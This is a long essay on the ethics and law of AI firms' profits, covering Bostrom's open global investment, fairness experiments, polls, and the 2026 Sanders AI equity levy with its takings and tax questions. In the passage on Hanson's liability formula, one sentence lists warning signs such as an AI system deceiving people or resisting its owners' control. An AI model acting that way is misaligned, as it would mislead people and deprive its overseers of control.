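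Governments have also intervened to help particular companies. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded the company. Somin objects to governments using subsidies and regulatory pressure to acquire such stakes. A subsidy makes it harder for owners to say they owe everything to their customers, but it doesn't make the public the owner of whatever it helped create. If the state had invested $10 billion of the example firm's $100 billion on the same terms as everyone else, its shares would be worth $300 billion. If it had instead given the $10 billion as an unconditional grant, it could hardly claim the shares later.

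AI firms are probably furthest from meeting the condition about costs to other people, if the technology is as dangerous as some of its developers fear. Higher electricity bills would be small by comparison. Suppose a firm created a one in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Even if we valued each life at only $1 million, far less than American regulators do, a fair charge for that risk would be $8 trillion, more than twice what the example firm is worth. Nobody knows the real probability, and the charge depends so heavily on it that setting one would be almost impossible.

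Courts can't collect damages after an extinction, so any payment would have to come earlier. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested making AI firms pay extra for smaller accidents that resemble the beginning of a catastrophe. His formula is

D = (M + H) × F^N

where D is the damages, H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the accident, such as an AI system that deceived people or resisted its owners' control. If H were $10 million, M $1 million and F 2, an accident with three warning signs would cost the firm $88 million. Firms might have to carry insurance, because a bad enough accident could cost more than they own. A firm that had paid such charges would have a stronger claim to its remaining profits than one that had exposed everybody to the risk for nothing.

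### Who could buy shares

Ordinary people had little chance to buy into the leading AI companies early. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) reports that in June 2025 anyone could buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, although a few insiders controlled them, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still private. Large institutions from countries friendly to the United States could probably negotiate a purchase of shares in the private companies. Other people could get only a diluted stake, by buying shares in a listed company that had invested in one of them. If a listed company worth $2 trillion held $50 billion of an AI lab's shares, someone who invested $1,000 in the listed company would have about $25 in the lab.

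Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the risks of AI, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. By the summer of 2025, the company was planning to raise money at a value of $170 billion. At that value, a $10,000 investment would have been worth $1.7 million, ignoring the effect of new shares. American law generally limited such private offerings to people with an income of at least $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home. The rule is meant to protect people who can't afford to lose their money, but it also means that most of those who didn't share in the gains never had the chance to take the risk. Dworkin's argument requires that they had that chance.

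### Bostrom's open global investment

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, proposes that the companies developing artificial general intelligence be open to investors worldwide. Governments would regulate these companies but promise not to seize them. Private individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign states could all buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Some shares might carry 1,000 times as many votes as others, so a company could sell the right to its profits widely while restricting control. Bostrom describes the model as close to what already exists and says he doesn't hold this view with great conviction.

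His main comparison is with an AGI project owned by the US government. On the Gini scale, where 1 is complete inequality, he puts world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. If all Americans owned equal parts of a national project, the world figure would be 0.96, because 4.2% of people would own everything (1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96). By this measure, selling shares to the world's investors would spread ownership slightly more equally than nationalisation. If many countries taxed the profits, share sales would compare even better.

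The comparison assumes that people would own AGI companies in the same proportions as they own shares in general. Founders and early investors hold so much of the leading AI firms that the true figure is probably higher. Both options leave most of humanity with almost nothing. If a fund divided half the shares equally among everyone in the world, and the other half followed the usual pattern of ownership, the figure would fall to about 0.46. Bostrom accepts that more inclusive arrangements are possible, but doubts that the people who now hold power would agree to them.

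To reassure investors, Bostrom wants governments to pledge, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them. Companies could also place data centres abroad, out of reach of a government that wanted to seize them. He also discusses a system that would let a group of foreign countries jointly shut down the data centres if the United States broke its word. These measures go well beyond announcing a tax rate in advance, because they would make it hard for later voters to reverse the commitments. Bostrom also expects politicians and wealthy people who own shares to defend the companies' property rights. He sees this as an advantage, but people who worry that rich owners already have too much political influence could see it as a reason to reject the plan.

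One version of Bostrom's model also conflicts with the conditions of a fair market. In it, a single company develops AGI, and governments may give it subsidies and tax breaks, hold back its competitors and agree not to enforce competition law against it. Its shareholders could hardly claim they had earned their gains in open competition. Before anyone invested, the public would have a good case for demanding a large share of the profits in exchange for the monopoly. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

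*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) reports Wei Dai's objection that the investment model would legitimise enormous fortunes for founders and early investors who, in Dai's opinion, have made human extinction more likely. Dai turned down Anthropic shares for this reason. On this view, a fair market should not reward people for imposing such a risk, let alone promise to protect the reward.

Bostrom replied that the economy does not generally pay people according to their effect on the risk of extinction. He thinks there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned by investing their time or money under the existing rules, and that moral praise or blame may be a better response. But he said his model allows some additional taxation, such as an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion or 1% of national output. Rates close to 100% would be confiscatory, and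 he left society to choose a lower rate.

His reply weakens the pledge considerably, because the pledge might then allow a 50% tax on very large gains. But the tax he gave as an example would raise little. The extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion would raise $190 billion if it applied to the example firm's whole gain of $2.9 trillion. If it applied to each owner separately, it would raise nothing unless someone owned more than a third of the firm.

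## What people judge fair in experiments and polls

Bostrom presumes that people should usually keep what they earned under the existing rules. Economists have tested how many people share that presumption by letting them redistribute money between strangers. Two people do a short task online, and one of them receives all the pay. A third person, called an impartial spectator, then decides whether to give some of it to the unpaid worker. The spectator neither gains nor loses money, and the paid worker can't refuse.

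*Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) follows this design with MBA students as the spectators. The workers spend five minutes on an encryption task. The winner is the better performer in some pairs and is chosen by luck in others. Moving the money sometimes has a cost, as a tax does when it discourages investment. The workers see only their final payment, so a winner never learns that a spectator took part of the prize.

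### Winning by a little and taking everything

AI may turn out to be a contest in which one firm finishes slightly ahead and takes most of the money. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2018) set up a small contest of this kind in *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Markets*. They gave online workers ten minutes to solve 24 puzzles. A worker could accept 5 cents for each correct answer or compete against another worker for 15 cents an answer. The loser got nothing beyond the $2 that everyone received for taking part. Only 202 of 654 workers chose to compete, although anyone with an even chance of winning would have earned more on average by competing.

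The spectators were 308 students at the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH). Each judged one pair of workers, and the pairs differed in how the winner had won and what the workers had known.

| What decided the winner | Winner's average share | Spectators who moved nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance, and both workers had chosen to compete | 86% | 58% |
| Performance, and the workers knew the rules but had no choice | 81% | 48% |
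| Performance, but the workers didn't know they could earn extra | 75% | 32% |
| A random draw | 59% | 12% |

After a random draw, most spectators split the money equally. In the bottom two rows the workers knew equally little, so performance by itself raised the share of spectators who moved nothing from 12% to 32%. Knowing the rules added another 16 percentage points. Choosing to compete added only 10, a difference that chance could explain with about 90 spectators in each group. So the workers' agreement to the contest may have mattered, but many spectators let the winner keep everything without it.

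Bartling and colleagues also tested whether the loser's work counted. Suppose the winner solves 20 puzzles and earns $3, while the loser solves 18. The winner could claim the whole $3 because the winner's answers produced it. The loser could claim $1.35, half of the $2.70 the loser would have earned if the winner had solved nothing. The Shapley value would also give the loser $1.35. The spectators mostly ignored this argument for sharing and seem to have given the loser a consolation prize instead. According to the paper's estimates, a loser who solved 18 puzzles received about 60 cents on average, and one who solved only ten received about 48 cents.

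This result weakens one popular argument for taxing founders. Alperovitz and Daly think inventors deserve less if somebody else was about to make the same thing. If the example firm had a rival that could have built a business worth $2.7 trillion, the reasoning that gives the loser $1.35 would give the rival's owners $1.35 trillion. Few of these spectators reasoned that way. Their choices fit Mankiw's impression that people rarely resent large incomes when the winner has obviously earned them.

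The students were about 22 years old on average, and 59% of them leaned to the right politically. Americans from the general population were less willing to leave the winner with everything. In experiments with more than 7,000 of them, about a third of spectators moved no money and winners kept about two thirds of it on average, according to NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* (2026). Among the Norwegians, 46% of spectators moved no money and winners kept 81%, averaged over the three groups in which performance decided the winner. The Americans also cared much more about who had won than about the margin, across political and educational groups.

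The spectators may have overlooked the margin. In *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Markets*, Bartling (2025) registered a plan for a follow-up with 3,000 spectators, a third of whom would answer extra questions to check that they had understood the information. NHH reports that a follow-up study found the same patterns. According to NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Takes-All Competitions* (2026), the spectators' choices were also correlated with their opinions on taxing top earners. This suggests that the choices reflect more than a reaction to an unfamiliar game.

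If spectators treated the example firm like one of these contests, they would on average leave its owners with $2 trillion, more than the $1.08 trillion the owners needed to expect. But the other $1 trillion would go to the runner-up, here a rival AI firm. Nobody in the experiment is in the position of the translator, who never entered the contest and lost her living because of it.

### Risks that people chose

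AI investors took a gamble as well as performing a task. In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) studied how people judge the results of gambles. Participants made choices about risk, and some later divided the resulting income. Many thought only the opportunities mattered, so if two people had faced the same options, neither owed the other anything. This is close to Dworkin's view of the casino. But most favoured some redistribution once they knew who had won and who had lost.

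Many participants also distinguished between luck and choice. Suppose Anna and Ben both take a gamble, which Anna wins and Ben loses, while Carl takes a smaller but certain sum. Someone who cares about this distinction will be more willing to move money from Anna to Ben than from Anna to Carl, because only luck separates Anna from Ben, while Carl chose not to gamble.

For AI, the same judgment would favour people who invested in a failed lab over people who kept their savings in the bank. That seems the wrong way round if the saver is a translator who could not have bought shares in a private AI company, because she resembles Carl only if she had the same options as Anna.

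It is rarely clear how much of a fortune came from luck. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a study of how flattering chatbots affect people's choices, includes a contest whose winner may have been decided by performance or by a coin flip. One participant discussed the contest with a chatbot, which put the chance of pure luck at 25%. The participant then gave the loser a sixth of the winner's money. One person's choice is not evidence of what most people think, but it resembles the judgment voters have to make about AI founders, though nobody can tell voters the odds.

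That experiment concerned advice from AI. No spectator experiment yet appears to have studied income that people earned by using AI, or that an AI system earned for its owner. An easy way to run one would be to have half the spectators judge a winner who solved the puzzles alone, and the other half a winner whose AI system solved them. In another version, the AI system could have learned from the loser's earlier answers, which would test how much people care about the complaint that writers and artists make against AI firms.

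### Americans, Norwegians and future executives

Judgments about fairness differ between countries. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, gave Americans and Norwegians identical choices about other people's pay, and the Americans accepted more inequality. The two groups differed in what they thought was fair, but not in how much they cared about the cost of redistribution.

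Education also had different effects in the two countries. Barr and Miller (2019) recount in *The effect of education, income inequality and merit on inequality acceptance* that highly educated Americans accepted significantly more inequality than less educated ones. In Norway, the less educated accepted slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The MBA students in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* left larger inequalities than the average American does, whether merit or luck had decided the winner. People who run AI companies and investment funds may therefore misjudge what the public would consider a fair share if they rely on their colleagues' opinions.

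Almås, Cappelen and two colleagues later extended this work to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, in *Fairness Across the World* (2022). People generally cared much more about the source of an inequality than about the cost of reducing it, but people in different countries disagreed about which sources were fair. An AI firm that earns money worldwide can't assume that a division acceptable to Americans would seem fair to its customers in Norway or Kenya.

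### Polls on public shares in AI firms

Polls ask about AI directly. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, shortly after news of Sanders's proposed levy. It described a bill that would make AI companies hand over half their shares to a publicly owned fund. About half the respondents read that Sanders had proposed it, and the others read only that a senator had.

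| Response | Sponsor not named (849 people) | Sanders named (841 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

Support was 69% when the question didn't name Sanders and 64% when it did. The poll's margin of error was 2.8 points for the whole sample, which implies about 4 points for each half, so the difference could be chance. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a larger gap among Republicans, with 59% support without his name and 48% with it. Among Democrats, 82% supported the unnamed senator's proposal.

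These figures probably overstate how settled people's opinions are. Most supporters chose "somewhat", and the question had no "don't know" option. Many people chose such an option when other questions in the same survey offered one. For example, 33% said they weren't sure whether AI companies propose regulations to protect the public or themselves. The levy question also left out the fact that the owners would receive no payment for their shares, and it included no argument against the plan.

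Another survey did include opposing arguments. CSAIP, a group that wants the gains from AI to reach all Americans, tested 79 economic policies with the polling firm Blue Rose Research and published the results on 28 August in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy, then had to support or oppose it. More respondents supported than opposed 61 of the 79 policies, and the twelve most popular each had at least 70% support.

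Jobs policies, such as retraining, polled significantly better than the other three groups: taxes, income support and public ownership. The policies included taxes on AI, a national wealth fund and "data dividends" (payments to people for their data). People may want displaced workers to get help without wanting the government to own AI companies. CSAIP warns that some policies large enough to match the disruption would struggle to win public support. Because CSAIP is a campaigning group with an interest in finding support for redistribution, this warning is more persuasive than its general conclusion that the public is on its side.

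Neither poll shows whether the owners' consent affects people's views. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) contrasts a possible donation of shares by OpenAI, which industry sources put at 1% to 5% of the company, with Sanders's compulsory 50%. People might prefer one plan to the other because of its size rather than because of whether the owners had agreed. Pollsters could test the effect of consent by asking half their respondents about a law that took 5% of the shares and the other half about a gift of 5%.

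### From a spectator's choice to an agreement

The experiments bear on consent because the spectators took money from winners who had not agreed to give it up. Most were willing to do so when luck had decided who won. Few people seem to accept Nozick's view fully, at least when the sum is a few dollars. But Bartling and colleagues had warned the workers who chose to compete that somebody might redistribute their earnings. For those workers, the transfer was more like a tax that investors knew about than a surprise levy.

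A spectator also differs from the person Buchanan and Tullock imagined, who wants insurance because she might lose. A spectator knows she will neither win nor lose, so she may redistribute less than she would agree to if her own income were at risk. Cappelen and colleagues found similar attitudes among spectators and people with money at stake, which partly answers this worry.

Averages also don't show who would object. Sugden wants a market that each participant can expect to benefit from, so it isn't enough that two thirds of Americans moved some money if the other third couldn't accept the transfer. The winners' opinions are also missing, and a founder who would give away part of a stranger's $3 might refuse to give up part of her own $30 billion.

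The stakes were also small. A winner in the puzzle contest could earn at most $3.60, and the loser still received $2. People might redistribute much more if the loser could no longer pay her rent. They might redistribute less if they thought a transfer would stop the next firm from starting. In the experiment, a transfer could not discourage the work because the workers had already finished it.

Even a perfect experiment would measure only what people think is fair. *What is wrong with winner takes all*, a 2025 philosophy article, argues that winner-takes-all outcomes involve a distinctive wrong, apart from the usual complaints about inequality. That argument could be sound even if every spectator let the winner keep everything, and Nozick's could be sound even if every voter supported the levy. Support from 69% of people in a poll also doesn't give the government a right to collect the levy.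 On the democratic view, Congress would still have to pass the law, after a debate in which the owners and everyone else could make their case.

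## Taxes and takings imposed after the investment was made

When Senator Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026, investors had already put hundreds of billions of dollars into the companies it would tax. Imposing a tax after the investment was made may oblige the government to pay for the shares it takes. It may also deter people from investing in new companies.

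The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee the same day. Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. In August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed a single sponsor and no action since the referral. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### What the Sanders bill would do

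The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics or large AI models. The tax would reach Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Because the threshold is based on sales, not profit, companies losing money would also have to pay. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split them off, and would then owe the tax only on the AI part. Axios compares this to separating online from offline business in 1998.

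Companies would pay in newly issued shares. Suppose the example firm has one billion shares worth $3,000 each. It would issue another billion to the public fund, and every share would then be worth $1,500. The private owners would keep all their shares, but their holdings would lose half their value. The fund would receive the same mix of share classes as the private owners hold. If the founders had shares with ten votes each, the fund would get an equal number of those.

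Sanders describes the tax as a one-time levy, but a company would also have to give the fund a new share for every share it later sold to investors or gave to its staff. Suppose the example firm raises $100 billion by selling shares. The fund would still own half the company, so in effect $50 billion of the new money would belong to the public. The existing private owners would bear that cost, and they would gain only if the firm turned the $100 billion into something worth more than $200 billion. If the firm borrowed the money instead, the fund would share the cost of repaying it, so the rule would push AI companies towards debt. Paying an engineer in shares would also cost the private owners twice as much as paying her the same amount in cash.

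Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would choose them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, the Senate would have to confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and elect as many representatives to each company's board as those votes allowed. The representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if this conflicted with the other owners' financial interests. With exactly half the votes, the fund could usually block a decision but not pass one on its own.

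The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, after costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Sanders's Senate office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, so this would come to $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Congress would have to vote for the money before any payment was made.

The source of the cash is also unclear. Axios reports that the fund could not sell its shares, though the text provides only that no payment may require a sale. If the money came from dividends, the example firm would have to pay out $150 billion a year to give the fund 5% of its $1.5 trillion stake, because half would go to the private owners. If AI companies lost value, the fund would bear half of the loss and its payments to the public would shrink, although the government would have paid nothing for its shares.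 Sanders's office says instead that the companies would bear the losses, not the government.

### A tax or a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. If the levy is a taking, Congress can still take the shares against the owners' wishes, but it must pay about $7 trillion for them, roughly what the federal government spends in a year. The legal dispute is therefore about payment, and neither side thinks the Constitution gives the owners a veto.

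Ilya Somin, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy two weeks before the bill came out, called the plan an obvious taking. He cited *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which a New York law had made a landlord let a cable company attach equipment to her roof. The Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is a taking however little space it uses. Somin argues that if occupying a small part of a roof is a taking, taking half of a company is too. He doesn't think it matters that Sanders calls the levy a tax, since a government could otherwise take over someone's house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights.

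*Loretto* is not a perfect fit, because taking shares doesn't involve physically occupying anyone's property. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) supports Somin's argument better. To keep raisin prices up, the US government required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking, even though the growers might get some money back when the government sold the raisins.

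In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz regard an equity levy as a tax in kind, meaning one paid in something other than money. Their precedent is *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that required oyster packers to give the state 10% of their empty shells, or the cash value. The Court treated the shells as "ordinary articles of commerce", and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think shares fit the same description.

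The raisin case, *Horne*, weakens this precedent considerably. The Court explained that Maryland's wild oysters had belonged to the state until it let people harvest them, while the raisins had always belonged to the growers. The Sanders bill describes AI as "a public resource", which would make AI shares more like the oysters if it were true in law. But Maryland's ownership was settled law, and Congress can't acquire a similar title to half an industry just by declaring that the industry depends on collective knowledge.

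Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the biggest obstacle is whether shares are fungible, meaning interchangeable, like dollars. Some earlier rulings suggest that collecting fungible assets under a general rule is a tax, while seizing a particular thing is a taking. Investors often treat publicly traded shares as nearly equivalent to cash, but shares in a private company, with special voting rights and no regular price, are much less like cash. No court has decided the question even for publicly traded shares.

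A tax set in dollars but payable in property also differs from a tax set as an amount of property. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), a Minnesota county had sold a woman's home for $40,000 to collect about $15,000 in property tax and penalties. The Supreme Court accepted that the county could sell the home to collect the debt, but ruled that it could not keep the other $25,000. The levy on AI companies would not be set in dollars, since each company would owe half its shares, whatever they were worth. Congress could reduce this problem by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies choose to pay it in shares.

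Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that issuing new shares merely dilutes the old ones rather than confiscating them. This isn't very convincing, because a homeowner forced to make the government an equal co-owner loses half her house even though her name stays on the deeds.

Their article also cites the tax scholar Ari Glogower (2024), who thinks courts are more likely to find a taking if the government singles out an individual, targets a particular piece of property or has a particular use for it in mind. The levy looks like a tax in that it would apply to every company above the threshold and Congress could spend the proceeds on almost any public purpose. But it targets one kind of property in one industry, and the government would keep the shares to use the votes. Somin regards control over how something is used as a key part of owning it. A levy of 5% or 10% in non-voting shares would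 therefore probably be easier to defend than the bill Bearer-Friend and Polcz now support. Their article did not envisage a controlling stake.

### Direct taxes and Moore v. United States

Even if the levy is a tax, it may be a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to apportion so that each state's share of the revenue matches its share of the population. Suppose two states have the same number of people, but residents of one own $900 billion of AI shares and residents of the other own $100 billion. To raise $100 billion from the two states, Congress would have to collect $50 billion in each, taxing the shares at under 6% in the richer state and 50% in the poorer one. Congress would be very unlikely to do this, so a ruling that the levy was a direct tax would probably end it.

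The Sixteenth Amendment (1913) exempts income taxes from apportionment. Excise taxes, which fall on goods or activities, don't have to be apportioned either. The Sanders bill describes its levy as an excise on AI activity. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), the Supreme Court accepted a tax on corporate profits as an excise on doing business as a corporation. But the levy depends on the company's shares, not on how much AI business it does in a year. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that people will probably view its economic effect as that of a property tax.

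Scholars disagree about how far the rule on direct taxes extends. David Schizer and Steven Calabresi argue that it covers taxes on wealth, as TaxProf Blog's *Wealth Taxes Under The Constitution* recounts. Glogower prefers a narrow rule but would limit Congress in other ways, based partly on whom a tax singles out and how heavy it is. A 50% tax on one industry might fail his test even if Congress didn't have to apportion it.

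The Supreme Court could have settled part of this question in *Moore v. United States* (2024) but did not. Charles and Kathleen Moore had invested $40,000 in KisanKraft, an Indian company that supplies tools to small farmers. The company reinvested its profits and never paid them a dividend. In 2017 Congress imposed a one-time tax on American shareholders on profits that such foreign companies had kept since 1986, and the Moores owed $14,729. They argued that this was not an income tax because they had not realised any income, meaning they had neither sold their shares nor received a payment from them.

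The Supreme Court ruled against the Moores by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the company had realised income, which Congress could treat as the shareholders' own. The majority expressly left open whether Congress may tax people on their wealth or on a rise in the value of shares they haven't sold. Four of the nine justices, including two who agreed with the result, took the view that income must be realised. The example firm's $3 trillion is mostly the value that investors place on future profits, so *Moore* gives little support to a tax on it.

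The Moores' tax also reached back three decades. A lower court rejected their complaint that this was unfair, and the Supreme Court did not rule on it. Courts usually allow retroactive taxes if Congress has a rational purpose and doesn't reach back too far. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), an executor had spent $11.2 million of an estate's money on shares and resold them two days later at a loss to claim a new tax deduction. A year later, Congress withdrew the deduction for such purchases, retroactively to when it was created, and the Supreme Court upheld this. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Court struck down the part of a 1992 law that charged a company for the health care of miners it had employed before 1966, though the justices in the majority disagreed about why.

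The Sanders levy would not be retroactive in this strict sense, because it would apply to shares that exist after the bill becomes law. It resembles a rise in property tax for people who have already bought their homes. They may have relied on the lower rate, but the law does not usually protect them from the increase. Investors who object that they relied on the old rules need a moral or economic argument as well as a legal one.

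### What the next investors would expect

A levy on the example firm after its success can't undo the original investment. So if nobody ever expected another levy, the state could take half the firm without discouraging any investment.

But the same reasoning would be just as good the next time. Before people invest, the state's best policy may be to promise them the return they need, but once they have invested, it can do better by breaking the promise. Economists call this time inconsistency, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made it famous in a 1977 article. Investors can foresee this, so they will consider what the state will want to do later as well as what it promises now.

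Suppose the next AI firm also needs $100 billion and has a 10% chance of success, but would be worth only $1.2 trillion if it succeeded. Without a levy, the average payoff is $120 billion, more than the $108 billion investors require. With a 50% levy, they would keep $600 billion if the firm succeeded, so the average payoff would be $60 billion. Whether they invest depends on how likely they think the levy is.

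| Chance that investors give to a 50% levy | Average payoff | Would they invest? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $120 billion | Yes |
| 10% | $114 billion | Yes |
| 20% | $108 billion | Only just |
| 50% | $90 billion | No |
| Certain | $60 billion | No |

Taking half of the first firm could therefore prevent the second from existing if it convinced investors that a repeat was more than 20% likely. The investors would lose their profit, and the second firm's customers would lose whatever they would have gained from it. The original example firm, by contrast, would be worth funding even if the levy were certain.

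Under the Sanders bill, a new company would owe the levy within 90 days of becoming large enough to qualify, according to the bill's official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The levy would surprise the owners of today's AI companies, but people who founded companies later would know about it from the start and could not complain of broken expectations. The $1.2 trillion firm would still go unfunded, because the levy takes half of everything, including the return investors need. If the levy applied only to value above $1.08 trillion, the owners would keep $1.14 trillion, and the investors' average payoff would be $114 billion.

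Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment in AI, but they think the harm from this would be small compared with the harm they expect from AI itself. Someone who wants AI development to slow down might even count the lost investment as a benefit. An equity levy is a crude way to slow development, though, because it would stop firms with modest financial prospects rather than those with dangerous products.

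A democracy will also find it hard to keep a levy secret. Congress has to publish a bill, hold hearings and vote, which gives owners months to prepare. The U.S. Senate text has rules against moving a company abroad to escape the tax, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest backdating the levy if necessary to prevent avoidance. Supporters want the democratic authorisation that comes from open debate, but that debate also gives investors time to avoid the levy, and the economic case for a one-off levy is strongest when nobody expects it.

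### Who should bear the risk of a new law

"Property, Utility, and Fairness" (1967), by the American legal scholar Frank Michelman, gives the best-known account of the harm done when the state defeats people's expectations. Michelman compares the net benefits of a public measure with two kinds of cost. Settlement costs are the time and effort of working out and paying compensation. Demoralisation costs arise when the state pays nothing. They include the distress of the losers and their sympathisers, and the work and investment lost because onlookers fear they will be next.

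Suppose a new road would ruin one hotel. Compensating the owner might cost $200,000 in fees for lawyers and valuers, while refusing would do $1 million of harm by making other owners afraid to build, so Michelman would have the city pay. If the road instead took $500 off the value of each of 10,000 houses, valuing every house might cost far more than the harm from disappointing the owners, and he would have the city build without paying. Under his test, the city should not build the road if its net benefits are smaller than either cost.

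Michelman designed his method for projects like roads, where the state can compensate the losers and still keep the road. Compensating AI owners in full would cancel the levy, because its purpose is to move wealth from them to the public. But his idea of demoralisation helps explain why some taxes frighten investors more than others. He thought people could bear accidental losses, such as those from an earthquake, more easily than losses that a majority had chosen to impose.

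He also proposed a test of fairness, influenced by Rawls. Refusing to compensate people is fair if they ought to be able to see that a general practice of refusing would, in the long run, be less risky for people like them than a general practice of compensating. An AI investor could accept that the state doesn't compensate taxpayers whenever it raises a tax, because otherwise it could hardly change the tax system at all. She would find it harder to accept a practice of taking half of whichever industry had just done well.

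Axios points out that the levy would dilute the holdings of pension funds and ordinary retirement savers, not just those of founders. Suppose an early investor paid $100 for a share in the example firm and a teacher's pension fund bought one for $3,000 the day before the announcement. The levy would leave each with a share worth $1,500. The early investor would still have 15 times what she paid, while the pension fund would have lost half of what it paid. A levy on each owner's gains would avoid this, but it would be a tax on shareholders, and Congress could not collect it simply by telling companies to issue new shares.

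Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar at Harvard, argued in "An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions" (1986) that investors don't deserve special protection from changes in the law. He considered the risk of a new law much like the risk that customers' tastes will change or that a rival will invent something better, and the state doesn't compensate investors for those risks. If it insured them against new laws, they would invest as though the law could never change. For example, a company that expected compensation for any future ban on noisy generators would have no reason to build a quieter data centre. Investors who dislike the risk can spread their money across many companies.

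Kaplow's argument implies that investors may already have received compensation for the risk of a levy, through a lower share price. Suppose a share will be worth $3,000 without a levy and $1,500 with one, and buyers think a levy has a 10% chance. They will pay only $2,850. If the levy arrives and the state compensates them in full, they will have received the $150 discount without bearing the risk it reflected. Anyone who has bought AI shares since June 2026 could have read about the Sanders bill. People who invested in 2016 had much less warning, although they knew that Congress could change the tax on their profits.

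Kaplow assumes that the new law is a good one, and his argument is strongest where society gains when people anticipate the law. Companies that expect a ban on noisy generators will build quieter ones, but expecting a levy on success may lead them to build nothing. So his argument supports making AI investors bear the risk of new safety rules, or of a charge for the harm they do, more than it supports a surprise levy on half their shares. It still answers the broad claim that the state must never change the rules once people have invested.

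### Promises that investors may not believe

Governments could try to reassure investors by promising to keep taxes on capital very low, and Bostrom would add treaties against confiscation. The American tax scholar Daniel Hemel has questioned whether investors would believe the tax promise. If very low taxes let a few owners become enormously rich, later voters will have more to gain from breaking it. A moderate tax could be more credible because voters would have less reason to demand a drastic one later.

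The economists Emmanuel Farhi, Christopher Sleet, Iván Werning and Sevin Yeltekin found a similar result in a 2012 model of governments that can't bind their successors. In their model, the best policy taxes capital at higher rates for richer people, partly because great inequality would tempt a later government to seize wealth and share it out.

Investors may find a small tax more reassuring than a promise of no tax. Suppose a government promises not to tax the next firm, but investors see an even chance that its successor will impose a 50% levy. Their average payoff is $90 billion, and they don't invest. If the government instead charges 5%, and investors put the chance of a later 50% levy at 5%, their average payoff is about $111 billion, and they invest. These probabilities are invented, and a small tax might do nothing to calm voters. It might even make the next increase easier.

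A government can also announce in advance how a tax will change. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar is sponsoring a House bill that would tax large AI companies on their tokens or revenue, raise the rate automatically if unemployment climbed, and spend the money on creating jobs. Investors could not know the future rate, but they would know that it depended on unemployment, so they would have less reason to fear a sudden levy if unemployment rose.

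### Britain's windfall tax of 1997

In 1997, Britain imposed a one-off tax on past gains. Conservative governments had sold state-owned telephone, gas, electricity, water, airport and railway companies to private investors. Many people thought the sale prices had been too low, because the companies' profits soon rose. The Labour Party campaigned on a promise to tax the gain, won the election in May, and announced the details in July.

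The government calculated what each company had been worth as nine times its average annual profit over up to four years after the sale. It then subtracted the price the state had sold the company for and taxed the difference at 23%. A company sold for £500 million that then made an average of £100 million a year would have had a calculated value of £900 million, so it would have owed 23% of £400 million, or £92 million. Because the tax depended on profits from earlier years, companies could not reduce it by working less or investing less.

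The tax raised about £5.2 billion in two instalments, and the government used the money mainly to help young and long-term unemployed people find work. The companies paid in cash and gave up no shares or votes. But like the Sanders levy, the tax fell on whoever owned the companies at the time, so the many people who had bought cheap shares from the state and already sold them at a profit paid nothing.

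Labour could argue that the public was recovering part of the price it should have received when the state sold the utilities. Sanders can't use that argument, because the US government never sold OpenAI or Nvidia to their owners. Labour's argument also gave British investors a reason to believe that the tax would not be repeated, since the state can sell a company too cheaply only once. But even the much lower British rate could be too high for a risky venture. If investors in the $1.2 trillion firm expected to lose 23% of everything above their original $100 billion, their average payoff, given a 90% chance of failure, would be about $95 billion, so they would not invest. The utilities had known customers and rarely faced such a high risk of failure.

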